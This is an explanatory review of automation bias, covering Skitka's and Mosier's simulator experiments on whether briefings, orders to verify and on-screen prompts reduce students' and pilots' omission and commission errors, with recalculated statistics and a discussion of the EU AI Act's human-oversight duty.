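# Instruction about automation bias and its effect on how people check automated advice

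## What automation bias is and what people are told about it

Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. It arises when people use a decision aid, a system that alerts them to events or recommends what to do but leaves the decision to them. Examples include flight computers, alarm systems in power stations, diagnostic software in hospitals and AI systems that rank job applicants for recruiters. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias in the 1990s, largely in simulated cockpits. In an experiment with two-person crews, Skitka and her co-authors define it as "the use of automation as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort.

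The definition concerns how a person reaches a decision, regardless of whether the decision is right. A driver who follows a navigation aid without checking the road signs shows automation bias on every trip, even though the driver usually arrives and the habit does harm only when the aid fails.

An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a navigation aid gives no instruction at an exit, and the driver goes past it although a large sign names the town. A commission error is following wrong advice from the aid although other available information contradicts it. For example, the aid directs the driver to turn left, and the driver goes the wrong way up a one-way street, past a no-entry sign. Skitka's definition of a commission error in *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, covers both a driver who never looked at the sign and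 one who saw it but believed the aid. Advice to look at the signs can help only the first driver.

Omission errors might be simple inattention, which people also show when they work without automation. To test this, Skitka had 80 undergraduates fly a simulated aircraft. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. At six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, while students without it missed 0.18. At six other events, the aid gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives. Only one student followed none, and 23.1% followed all six.

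The joystick task affects how far these figures generalize. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on the related concept of complacency, which is lax monitoring of an automated process. They found complacency in both experts and novices when manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. Skitka's students had to divide their attention in this way, unlike a reviewer with a single file and no time limit.

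### Five kinds of instruction

Training is a standard recommendation against automation bias. For example, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends it alongside better design and processes. But "training" covers at least five interventions that give people different things, and an experiment on one is weak evidence about the others.

The simplest instruction is a reliability notice, in which the instructor tells people that the aid is good but can be wrong, without mentioning human bias. Skitka's students, for example, heard that the aid was not completely reliable, that it could give faulty information or fail to detect an event, and that their other instruments were always accurate. The information about the instruments is a useful addition because it gives people something to check the aid against, whereas a bare notice doesn't include any way to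 deal with the aid's errors.

An order to verify adds the rule that people must check every piece of advice against independent information before they act on it. It does not explain why someone who agrees with the rule would still break it.

A bias briefing supplies that explanation. The instructor names automation bias, describes omission and commission errors and explains how to avoid them, so that the subject is now the person as well as the machine. (Students who received such a briefing in the crew experiment made fewer commission errors, though not fewer omission errors.)

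Notices, orders and briefings usually come before the work begins, and a person may have forgotten them by the fortieth recommendation. An on-screen prompt reminds the user at the moment of decision, for example with a line under each recommendation asking them to check it. But a prompt that accompanies a recommendation cannot appear when the aid produces none, so it cannot directly prevent an omission error.

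Failure exposure can be done without any explanation. Trainees practice with the aid and encounter its actual errors. They see what a failure looks like and how little warning comes with it, and some discover that they went along with it, which they could not learn from a notice. Trainers can combine these methods, but an experiment that compares a group given both a briefing and a prompt with a group given neither cannot show which of the two made the difference.

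### What would count as success

Instruction succeeds if people catch more wrong advice without rejecting so much more right advice that the gain disappears. In an invented example, a reviewer must accept or reject 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The table shows her results with no briefing and after each of two invented briefings.

| | Wrong advice caught (of 10) | Right advice rejected (of 90) | Wrong decisions in all |
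|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 3 | 2 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| Briefing A | 6 | 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Briefing B | 6 | 12 | 4 + 12 = 16 |

Both briefings double the number of errors she catches, but Briefing B also makes her so suspicious that she ends with nearly twice as many wrong decisions as before. In general, let *p* be the share of advice that is wrong, *c* the rise in the proportion of wrong advice she catches, and *r* the rise in the proportion of right advice she rejects. The total number of wrong decisions falls only if *p* × *c* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *r*. With one recommendation in ten wrong, *c* must be more than nine times *r*. The more accurate the aid, the smaller *r* must be relative to *c*. Where one error does more harm than the other, as a missed tumour does more harm than a second scan, each side of the inequality must be multiplied by the harm its error does, and many needless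 rejections may then be justified.

In Skitka's study, students with the aid made omission and commission errors but still responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for students without it, so blanket distrust of the aid would have made them less accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that measures against automation bias may lead people to discount a system's output too heavily. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for a related tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even after seeing that the algorithm is more accurate.

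Researchers can measure the effect of instruction by what people say about their own liability to the bias, how much they verify, and how many errors they catch. These measures can give different results. Suppose ten clerks in an insurance office review claims with software that recommends payment or refusal. Each clerk sees 50 claims, and the software is wrong on five. Before a briefing, three of the ten agree that they sometimes accept a recommendation without thinking it through; afterwards, nine agree. Each clerk also opens the original file for 20 claims, up from 10. Yet each still catches two of the five errors, because the additional checks go to claims that look odd and the software's mistakes are in claims that look ordinary. A researcher would find a large effect using a questionnaire, a moderate one using a log of opened files, and none using the number of errors caught.

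A similar gap appears in the flight simulation. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students estimated on average that it announced about 81%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its directives by about as much. All of them recalled that the other instruments were accurate. They still followed about two thirds of the aid's wrong directives. The students were aware that the aid could make mistakes, but not that they could too. Every student with the aid had received the reliability notice, so the experiment cannot show how many errors the notice prevented.

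Verification is a better measure than stated awareness, if researchers observe it directly. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who described their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so people's own accounts of what they checked are poor evidence. The number of errors caught comes closest to measuring what matters, but counting them requires someone to know which advice was wrong. Experimenters know because they plant the errors, but often nobody in an office has that information.

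### The duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many systems for education, credit scoring and asylum. Under paragraph 4(b), the provider, typically the company that develops the system, must supply it in a way that enables the people who oversee it "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page marks no amendment to the article. However, an amending act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) cites as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, changed the implementation timetable. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for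 the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

Paragraph 4(b) corresponds roughly to a bias briefing. The point before it, which asks that overseers understand the system's capacities and limitations, is nearer to a reliability notice. For remote biometric identification the article goes further and imposes something like an order to verify: the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. (There is an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where Union or national law considers this disproportionate.)

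Laux and Ruschemeier find it uncertain whether the legislator considered awareness an adequate remedy for automation bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will read the duty as a requirement to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. The text gives that reading some support, since the Act refers only to enabling awareness, and an overseer may ignore even the best manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject it because Article 14 also requires that people can *effectively* oversee the system. They argue that this requirement loses its meaning if nobody assesses whether a measure works, and that the provider must do more if awareness proves insufficient. Their reading points towards judging a measure by whether overseers catch errors, whereas the narrow reading would accept overseers saying they are aware of the bias, or even less.

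The Act's division of responsibility complicates their argument. The provider controls the system's design and instructions, but the deployer controls workload, staffing and most training, all of which affect how far people over-rely on a system. Article 14 places the duty on the provider alone. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers have a parallel duty under Article 26, which requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and support. *Automation Bias als Rechtsproblem*, a FernUniversität in Hagen poster from Ruschemeier's research project, presents verifiability as the minimum requirement for human oversight. It lists the difficulty of verifying the system, the user's ability to verify and the working conditions as factors, and describes them as non-compensatory, meaning that strength in one does not make up for weakness in another.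 On that view, a thorough briefing does not help an overseer who has no access to the original documents.

The divided responsibility also gives providers an incentive to protect themselves by attaching doubts to every output, while needless rejections harm the deployer and the people whose cases it decides. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may permit this, because automation bias is the only cognitive bias it names. They think this choice may reflect a preference for human autonomy, under which wrongly overruling a machine is a lesser fault than wrongly following it. In the inequality above, the law would then give more weight to the harm from accepting wrong advice.

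Enforcement would be hard on either reading, because awareness is an internal state and one bad decision rarely shows that a bias produced it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers were told and check the time stamps of their decisions for signs of inattention. The right answer may still be in dispute. In an example they take from Langer and colleagues, a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% threshold for fairness, but an overseer may judge the selection fair because the numbers are so small. Whether the overseer has made a mistake depends on whose standard of fairness applies, and EU non-discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics.

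Official guidance has not settled any of this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining when overseers recognise automation bias as an open challenge. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 dealt only with which systems count as high-risk and left the obligations themselves to later guidance. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI systems. A provider's obligations would then depend partly on the findings of experiments with briefings, prompts and practice.

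## An experiment that gave students three different briefings

In a single experiment, Skitka and her colleagues compared the effects of a reliability notice, an order to verify and a bias briefing on students flying the simulated aircraft. They already had evidence from the 80-student study that people still make many errors after a reliability notice. Everyone who flew with the aid in that study had been told it could fail.

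### What the 80 students believed about the aid

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press account of the study, reports that students with the aid erred on 41% of unannounced events and 65% of wrong directives. Students without the aid missed only 3% of the same unannounced events. That figure is low partly because the scoring was lenient. Skitka counted any button press, even of the wrong button, as noticing the event. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly for the other group, only the right response counted, and students without the aid scored 71.85, or 82%.

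On those 88 events, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 83.03, about 11 more than students without it. Subtracting these scores from the totals for all 100 events shows that on the other 12, where the aid was silent or wrong, students with the aid got about 5.6 right and students without it about 11.8. Instruction could therefore recover roughly six correct responses per student, but it could easily do harm if it made students lose the 11 they had gained with the aid.

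On average, the students underrated the aid's accuracy, so overrating it cannot explain the average loss. Differences between students are more informative. After the flights, Skitka asked the students with the aid what they thought of it and correlated their answers with their errors. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a positive one here means students who agreed more strongly, or gave a higher estimate, made more errors.

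| What the student reported | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| The aid helped me respond more accurately | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| The aid let me off-load responsibility | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Estimated share of events the aid failed to announce | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| Estimated share of directives that were wrong | −0.35 | −0.44 |

All of these except the two in the third row were statistically significant. Students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors. Skitka reverses this in one sentence, writing that the students who felt the aid was most reliable were the least likely to make errors, which contradicts both the table and her own description of it a few lines earlier. She also finds the overall pattern somewhat contradictory, but most of the apparent contradiction disappears once that sentence is corrected. The students who thought best of the aid made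 the most errors, even though the group as a whole rated it too low.

The correlations come from 39 students and do not show causation. Catching errors may have caused the distrust, because a student who catches a wrong directive learns that the aid issues them and will afterwards give a higher estimate of its failures. The same doubt applies to the strongest correlation, between off-loading responsibility and following wrong directives, because students who had relied on the aid may have accurately described what they did. Still, the answers about responsibility correlated more strongly with errors than the estimates of accuracy did, and a reliability notice covers only accuracy. This gives some reason to try instruction about the user as well as the machine.

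### What each group heard

For the crew experiment, Skitka had 48 students fly alone and 96 fly in pairs. A second person might help, since two people have two chances to notice an event and people often work harder in company. But people also tend to make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

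In each pair, one student was the pilot, who held the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the gauges and the map, and had to work through 75 two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio duties. Over each crew's four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives, for example by reporting that a gauge was in its red zone when it was not.

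All the students heard much the same reliability notice as in the earlier study. The groups differed in what came next:

- Students with ordinary training heard that they *could* check the gauges and the map to verify the aid's directives.
- Students with the order to verify heard that they *must* check every directive in this way.
- Students with the bias briefing heard that people who have automated aids tend to over-rely on them. The experimenters explained omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, which included watching the instruments even when the aid was silent. These students, too, had to verify every directive.

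In earlier studies, Skitka's group had told students only that they could verify the automated advice. The researchers deliberately changed "could" to "must" because they thought a requirement alone might be enough to reduce commission errors. The bias briefing included the same requirement, so comparing it with ordinary training tests the combined effect of the requirement and the explanation of bias. Only a comparison with the briefing that simply required students to verify can show what the explanation adds.

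For half of the crews, the experimenters also displayed the word "Verify" on screen with every directive from the aid. They varied this prompt independently of the training, so its effect can be separated from that of the briefing.

### Fewer wrong directives followed

Crews followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong directives, and almost 80% followed at least two. Skitka found that only the training made a difference. Neither the prompt nor a second crew member had a detectable effect.

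| Instruction | Wrong directives followed (of 6) | Share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (may verify) | 3.84 | 64% | 1.61 |
| Order to verify (must verify) | 3.31 | 55% | 2.12 |
| Bias briefing, with the order to verify | 2.59 | 43% | 1.72 |

The 64% under ordinary training is almost the same as the 65% among the 80 students, who had received similar instructions, so the baseline looks dependable. The bias briefing cut commission errors by about a third from that baseline. But crews that had just heard what a commission error is, and that they must check every directive, followed more than two in five of the wrong ones.

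Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely crews in the same group varied. For the bias briefing compared with ordinary training, *d* is 0.75. By a common convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a random crew given the bias briefing would do better than a random crew given ordinary training about 70% of the time. For the bias briefing compared with the order to verify, *d* is only 0.37.

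### The printed test result does not fit the averages

Skitka's NASA report gives the test of the three groups as *F*(2, 72) = 12.80. *F* compares the variation between groups with the variation inside them. It is usually close to 1 when the instruction makes no difference, and a value above about 3.1 would be significant at the 5% level here. A value of 12.80 would be very strong evidence of a difference, because chance alone produces a value at least that high in only about 2 of every 100,000 experiments. But the averages and standard deviations in the same paragraph of the report give a much smaller *F*.

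The calculation needs the size of each group, which the report does not give. An equal split of the 96 crews would put 32 in each group, and several other figures support this assumption. With groups of that size, the three averages correspond to whole numbers of errors (123, 106 and 83), which total 312, or exactly 3.25 per crew. The group figures also reproduce the reported standard deviation for all crews, 1.88. A balanced design would also produce the 72 in the test result, because two crew sizes, three kinds of training, two prompt conditions and two orders of flights make 24 combinations, and 96 − 24 = 72.

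With 32 crews in each group, the calculation runs as follows.

1. The group averages differ from the overall average of 3.25 by +0.59, +0.06 and −0.66. The squares of these differences add up to 0.787.
2. Multiplying by 32 crews and dividing by 2 (the number of groups minus one) gives the variation between groups: 0.787 × 32 ÷ 2 = 12.6.
3. The variation inside the groups is the average of the squared standard deviations: (1.61² + 2.12² + 1.72²) ÷ 3 = 3.35.
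4. *F* is the ratio of the two: 12.6 ÷ 3.35 = 3.76.

An *F* of about 3.8 is still significant, because a value at least that large would occur roughly 3% of the time if the instructions made no difference. But it is only moderate evidence that the instructions had an effect.

The larger value might have been right if crew size, prompt and flight order, which Skitka's full analysis also took into account, explained much of the variation inside the training groups. The figure in step 3 would then shrink and *F* would rise. But for *F* to reach 12.80, that figure would have to fall from 3.35 to 0.98, so the other factors and their combinations would have to explain over three quarters of that variation. Effects that large would have been unmistakable, and Skitka found none. The printed 12.80 is close to the 12.6 in step 2, so someone may have copied the wrong column from the computer output,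 though this is a guess. The 80-student study doesn't have the same problem. With 39 students in one group and 40 in the other, its averages and error terms give *F* values of 44.2, 26.4 and 5.0 for missed events, ordinary events and overall performance, almost exactly as printed.

The smaller *F* also affects the comparisons between pairs of groups. Skitka compared every pair with Tukey's test, which sets a stricter standard to allow for the number of comparisons. She reports that the briefed group made fewer commission errors than either of the others. On the recalculated figures, two groups must differ by about 1.1 errors to pass the test (3.4 × √(3.35 ÷ 32), where 3.4 is the tabulated value for three groups of this size).

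| Comparison | Difference in errors | 95% range | Passes Tukey's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias briefing and ordinary training | 1.25 fewer | 0.2 to 2.3 fewer | Yes |
| Bias briefing and order to verify | 0.72 fewer | 1.8 fewer to 0.4 more | No |
| Order to verify and ordinary training | 0.53 fewer | 1.6 fewer to 0.6 more | No |

Students given both the order and the explanation did better than those given ordinary training, but the data don't show whether the explanation added anything to the order. That second comparison matters most for a duty to make people aware of automation bias. Average results were better with the explanation, but the range includes both a sizeable benefit and no benefit.

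Skitka concludes that telling students they must verify did not reduce commission errors, but crews given this order made about half an error fewer than crews with ordinary training. That difference is too small for an experiment of this size to distinguish from chance. Error counts also varied most among these crews, with a standard deviation of 2.12, perhaps because some students obeyed the order and others ignored it. The prompt's effect is harder to judge because the report gives no averages for it. With 48 crews on each side, a difference of less than about 0.7 errors would probably have gone unnoticed.

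### Omission errors and a conflict between abstracts

Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%), and Skitka found no significant effect of training, crew size or the prompt. One might have expected the bias briefing to help, since it told students to keep watching the instruments when the aid was silent.

The absence of a significant effect is weak evidence that the briefing did nothing for omission errors. They varied about as much as commission errors did, with a standard deviation of 1.81, so two training groups would again have had to differ by roughly 1.1 errors to pass Tukey's test. Starting from an average of 1.85, the briefing would have had to prevent more than half of all omissions. It could have prevented a quarter of them and left no clear trace in the results. (There are also reasons to expect that unannounced events are harder to catch than wrong directives.)

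Readers who know the experiment only from abstracts may have learned the opposite result. The abstract of a 1998 conference paper, which covers this experiment and a parallel one with professional pilots, states that training on automation bias reduced *omission* errors in students. The journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), states that the training "successfully reduced commission, but not omission, errors". The NASA report agrees with the journal version in both its results and its discussion, and gives averages for each group, so "omission" in the conference abstract is most likely a mistake. It wrongly implies that the briefing made people notice what the aid misses, which the experiment found no sign of.

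The journal abstract confirms which kind of error decreased, but it gives no averages or test results, so it does not show whether the correct *F* is 12.80 or 3.8. The NASA report contains other small errors. In discussing the 80 students, Skitka says that those with the aid were 65% accurate on the unannounced events, but they missed 2.44 of the six on average, which makes their accuracy 59%. The 65% is probably the error rate for wrong directives, reported in the wrong sentence.

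### How the briefing may have worked

The experimenters counted button presses but did not record where the students looked. A briefed student who ignored a wrong directive may have checked the gauge first, or may just have become slower to obey the aid. Only checking the gauge is verification, and the two behaviors would have different consequences in ordinary work.

Three further studies in the NASA report give some indirect evidence on this point. Skitka wanted to know whether people who follow a wrong directive have failed to look at the other information, or have seen it and trusted the computer more. In one study, 70 students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students then chose which engine to shut down 18 times, each time with figures for how reliable the computer and the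 gauges were. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students had no general preference for the computer. Most followed whichever source was more reliable. Similar studies about a car and a nuclear power plant also found no general preference for automated information.

Skitka concludes that the students in the simulator had mostly failed to look at the gauges. If she is right, instruction could realistically help, because it needs to change only where people look and not how they weigh what they find. But the students in the written studies could see both readings, were given exact reliability figures, and did not have to operate a joystick. Their results show that people can choose sensibly between two sources under those conditions. They are weaker evidence about what students did in the simulator, where looking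 at a gauge meant taking their eyes off a moving target.

The simulator was a favourable place to test instruction in one respect, because the gauges and the map were always right and a student who checked them properly would have no reason to reject good advice. In most offices, the independent information is incomplete or open to interpretation. Checking could still lead to a miss in the simulator, since a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds in the red zone and a response after that came too late to count. Skitka's report doesn't show how the three groups performed on the events where the aid was right, so readers can't tell whether the briefing reduced the total number of errors. In the 80-student study, the aid had given six wrong directives and had been right at 88 events. With that mix, avoiding 1.25 commission errors would not reduce the total if the briefed students also mishandled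 1.25 more of the 88 events, a change of only 1.4 percentage points.

The timing was also favourable, because only a demonstration and five minutes of practice separated the briefing from the flight. The explanation was still fresh, and the students may have guessed which errors the experimenters were counting. Skitka describes the result as preliminary and encouraging, and asks for more research on training. She told Aviation Today that there were no quick and easy answers to automation bias, but that pointing out potential errors during training was the most immediate step available.

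## The same instruction given to airline pilots

Airline pilots cross-check instruments as part of their job, which Skitka's students had never done. A briefing on automation bias might therefore build on their good habits, or it might only tell them what they already know. Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center first studied how pilots err when flying alone, then tested whether a briefing or an on-screen prompt helps two-person crews.

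### Single pilots and a false fire warning

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick tested commercial pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Each pilot flew a simulator alone. According to Aviation Today, the route was Los Angeles to San Francisco and the displays were very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The automation failed several times without an alert, and the pilots missed 55% of these failures. Students missed 41% of unannounced events in one of Skitka's experiments and 31% in the other. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but professional experience clearly did not remove the problem.

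The pilots also received one piece of wrong advice. The engine indication and crew alerting system (EICAS), which displays engine readings and warnings, showed an engine fire that no other indicator confirmed. Every pilot shut the engine down, although Aviation Today reported that "virtually all" did.

While the pilots prepared for the flight, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

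The reminder was itself a kind of instruction, since it described what pilots could check the warning against. If every pilot shut the engine down, the reminder prevented no errors on this event.

In the questionnaire, the pilots judged shutting down the engine to be the less safe choice. That makes it harder to defend their shutdowns as caution, even though a pilot might reasonably act on thin evidence because an airliner can fly on one engine and a real fire can destroy it. Aviation Today also mentions an experiment by other researchers in which 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's state shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with paper checklists. The fault in that experiment may have been different, so the 25% can't be used as a baseline for Mosier's pilots. But the experiment suggests that professional crews don't shut down an engine at every sign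 of trouble, and that their equipment affects whether they do.

The questionnaire is imperfect evidence of what the pilots knew in flight, because asking whether one message is enough to diagnose a fire practically leads them to say no. In the air, they have to think of the question themselves while an alarm requires them to act. Skitka's students similarly chose sensibly in the written studies but often not in the simulator. Both groups could state or apply the right rule on paper, so an instructor will learn little from a written quiz about what trainees will do with the aid running.

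Aviation Today suggests self-doubt as another explanation for the shutdowns. A pilot who has not followed events closely may think it more likely that he has missed something than that the hardware or software is at fault. This is a journalist's suggestion, not a finding, but it matters for the design of a briefing. Telling pilots that the machine can be wrong addresses excessive trust in it, but is less help to a pilot who has lost track of the flight and has no understanding of his own to check the warning against.

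### Remembering evidence that was never there

When the pilots described the false fire afterwards, 67% recalled at least one further indication of fire, though the simulator had shown none. Mosier's group calls this "phantom memory".

About a third of the pilots remembered no supporting evidence, so by their own account they acted on the EICAS message alone, which they also said a pilot should not do. The other two thirds believed they had followed the rule. They remembered a warning and a confirmation, and the shutdown was correct on that evidence.

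The study cannot show when the false memory formed. A pilot may have thought he saw the second indication during the flight, because he expected it and glanced at the display too quickly. Or he may have inferred it later, when he had to explain his decision. If the memory formed during the flight, an instruction to verify could fail even with a pilot who tries to follow it, because he would think he had already checked. If it formed afterwards, the instruction might still work, but a pilot who failed to check would not remember failing and so would see nothing to correct.

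In both cases, the pilot's own account is unreliable. If an airline asks crews whether they confirmed a warning before acting, they will answer honestly but incorrectly, and the airline will conclude that its training works. A better measure is a record made at the time, such as a log of which display pages the crew opened, or a procedure in which one pilot reads out the actual value of a second indicator before the other touches the fire handle. A pilot who hasn't looked at the indicator will find it harder to give a number from expectation than to answer "confirmed".

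### The briefing and the prompt with two-person crews

Airliners normally have two pilots, and part of each pilot's job is to catch the other's mistakes. Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell therefore repeated the research with crews in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001). In their study, 48 pilots of highly automated aircraft flew in pairs in a reduced version of Ames's Advanced Concepts Flight Simulator, which Skitka calls the mini-ACFS. The crews flew a control flight and several experimental flights, which again included the false engine fire.

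The experiment ran in parallel with Skitka's crew experiment and tested the same remedies. Some crews received explicit training about automation bias and the errors it causes, and some saw prompts on their displays to verify the automation's output.

Neither remedy had a detectable effect on errors. Crews still made omission and commission errors, and the phantom memory of a confirmed fire appeared again, even though a second pilot might have been expected to say that he had seen no confirmation. This suggests that a colleague is less of a safeguard than is assumed in two-pilot procedures, at least when both pilots have read the same alarming message.

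Mosier's group concluded that automation bias persists when pilots fly in crews rather than alone. This conclusion should be treated with caution because, as Skitka points out, the Ames experiment tested only two-person crews. Any comparison with single pilots has to use those studied in 1998, who differed from the crews in other ways too. The lack of a solo group does not affect the test of the briefing and the prompt, which compares crews with other crews.

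Crews' performance on the control leg and the importance of the event did predict how well they performed on the experimental legs. Some crews, then, were consistently more careful than others. Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that some people may be innately more vigilant, but training, airline procedures or general skill could produce the same pattern. Attitude could also explain it, since *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more.

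The effect of importance suggests that crews ration their attention, which is sensible when nobody can watch everything. This may limit what a general instruction to verify can achieve, because crews will probably apply it to the items they already consider worth checking. The false fire fits this pattern less well. A fire is among the most important events in a cockpit, but its importance seems to have made the single pilots act faster without making them check further.

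### How large an effect the crew study could have found

A result of "no effect" is informative only if the experiment would probably have detected a real effect. Forty-eight pilots make 24 two-person crews, and crews should be counted rather than pilots because two pilots in one cockpit share the same flight and the same mistakes. If the crews were split evenly, 12 had the briefing and 12 did not.

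For two groups of *n* crews each, the smallest difference that an experiment will detect in four cases out of five is roughly

*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ *n*)

As before, *d* is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detection. With *n* = 12 the formula gives 1.14, and a correction for small samples raises this to 1.2. In Skitka's experiment, the bias briefing lowered students' commission errors by 0.75 standard deviations compared with ordinary training. The table shows how often experiments of different sizes would detect an effect of that size.

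| Crews in each group | Smallest effect detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting an effect of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 29% |
| 12 | 1.2 | 42% |
| 29 | 0.75 | 80% |

If the briefing helped pilots as much as it helped students, an experiment with 12 crews in each group would have missed the effect more than half the time. The row for eight crews applies if Mosier's group divided the pilots among three kinds of training, as Skitka did with the students. Mosier's group would have needed 58 crews, or 116 pilots, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

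An effect of 1.2 standard deviations is very large. On the students' scale it is about two errors out of six, so the briefing would have had to cut the average number of wrong directives followed from 3.84 to about 1.8. Smaller improvements would still have been useful to an airline, but they could easily have gone undetected in the experiment. Even if briefed and unbriefed crews had averaged the same number of errors, the 95% range for the true effect would run from 0.85 standard deviations better to 0.85 worse.

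The false fire shows the problem more simply, because a crew either shuts the engine down or does not. Suppose that all 12 unbriefed crews shut it down, as the single pilots had, and that the briefing reduced shutdowns by a third, about as much as it reduced commission errors among students. Then 4 of the 12 briefed crews would keep the engine running. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, gives a 9% probability of a result at least this uneven if the briefing had no effect. That exceeds the usual 5% threshold, so researchers would report no significant effect unless a fifth briefed crew also kept the healthy engine running.

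The control leg could have improved the odds of detecting the briefing's effect. If crews differ consistently, researchers can subtract the part of each crew's score that its control leg predicts, which leaves less variation to obscure the effect. With a correlation of *r* between the control leg and later performance, the smallest detectable effect is multiplied by √(1 − *r*²). A correlation of 0.6 would lower it from 1.2 to 0.96. Reaching the students' 0.75 would require a correlation of nearly 0.8, which is high for a handful of events, although Mosier's group found that the control leg was one of the two best predictors.

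None of this shows that the briefing worked on pilots. There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect in a cockpit than in Skitka's laboratory. Pilots have practised the response to a fire warning for years, and Aviation Today notes that instructors who once taught them to trust their instruments now teach them to trust the computer too. A short briefing has to counteract all that training, whereas the students had learned to use their aid only minutes earlier. Pilots also have many more displays to search when verifying a warning than the students' four gauges and a map. However, an experiment of this size is even less able to detect a smaller effect.

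### The verdict that training cannot prevent the bias

Parasuraman and Manzey stated in their 2010 review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Their claim, which later writers often cite as a settled finding, rests on two experiments, Skitka's with students and Mosier's with pilots. In one of the two, the briefing reduced commission errors by about a third.

Both experiments support the verdict if "prevent" means eliminating the errors entirely. Briefed students still followed 43% of the wrong directives, and briefed pilots made errors much as other pilots did. But if the verdict means that instruction makes no difference, the student experiment contradicts it and the pilot experiment is too small to settle the question. A hospital or an airline deciding whether a briefing is worth an afternoon needs to know whether it would reduce errors, and the verdict does not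 answer that.

The data don't establish that pilots are harder to instruct than students, because the two experiments conflict less than "worked with students, failed with pilots" implies. Taking the pilot effect as exactly zero, with 12 crews in each group, the two results differ by 0.75 standard deviations. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time even if the briefing worked equally well on students and pilots.

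Combining the two experiments gives a rough estimate of the briefing's effect. Weighting each by its precision gives the larger student experiment about two and a half times the weight of the smaller pilot one. Averaging the student effect of 0.75 with an assumed zero for the pilots then gives an effect of about 0.54, with a 95% range from 0.1 to 1.0. This probably overstates the benefit, because it takes only commission errors from the student experiment, where the briefing did best, and combines them with a general null result from pilots. Still, the best estimate remains a moderate benefit when the small null result is added to the larger positive one.

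The pessimistic reading has more support in other parts of the record. No one found a reduction in omission errors in either experiment, and the word "Verify" on the screen made no detectable difference to students or pilots. These results are also imprecise, but they agree. In 2010 it would have been fair to say that a bias briefing had reduced commission errors in one experiment but not detectably in a smaller one, and that nothing had yet reduced omission errors.

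The review's sentence about "training" also covers more kinds of training than anyone had tested. Both experiments gave the briefing within a simulator study, and neither provides much evidence about courses that last for weeks, or about crews who repeat the exercise every six months, as airline pilots do with other emergencies.

### What aviation regulators recommend

Regulators have continued to recommend training, but mostly about the machine rather than the pilot. Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, stresses in its pilot booklet on cockpit design and automation, *Safety behaviours human factor for pilots 10 design automation* (2021), that pilots need to understand the strengths and limitations of technology and that training should take these into account. The booklet also covers mode awareness errors, in which a pilot is mistaken about what the automation is set to do.

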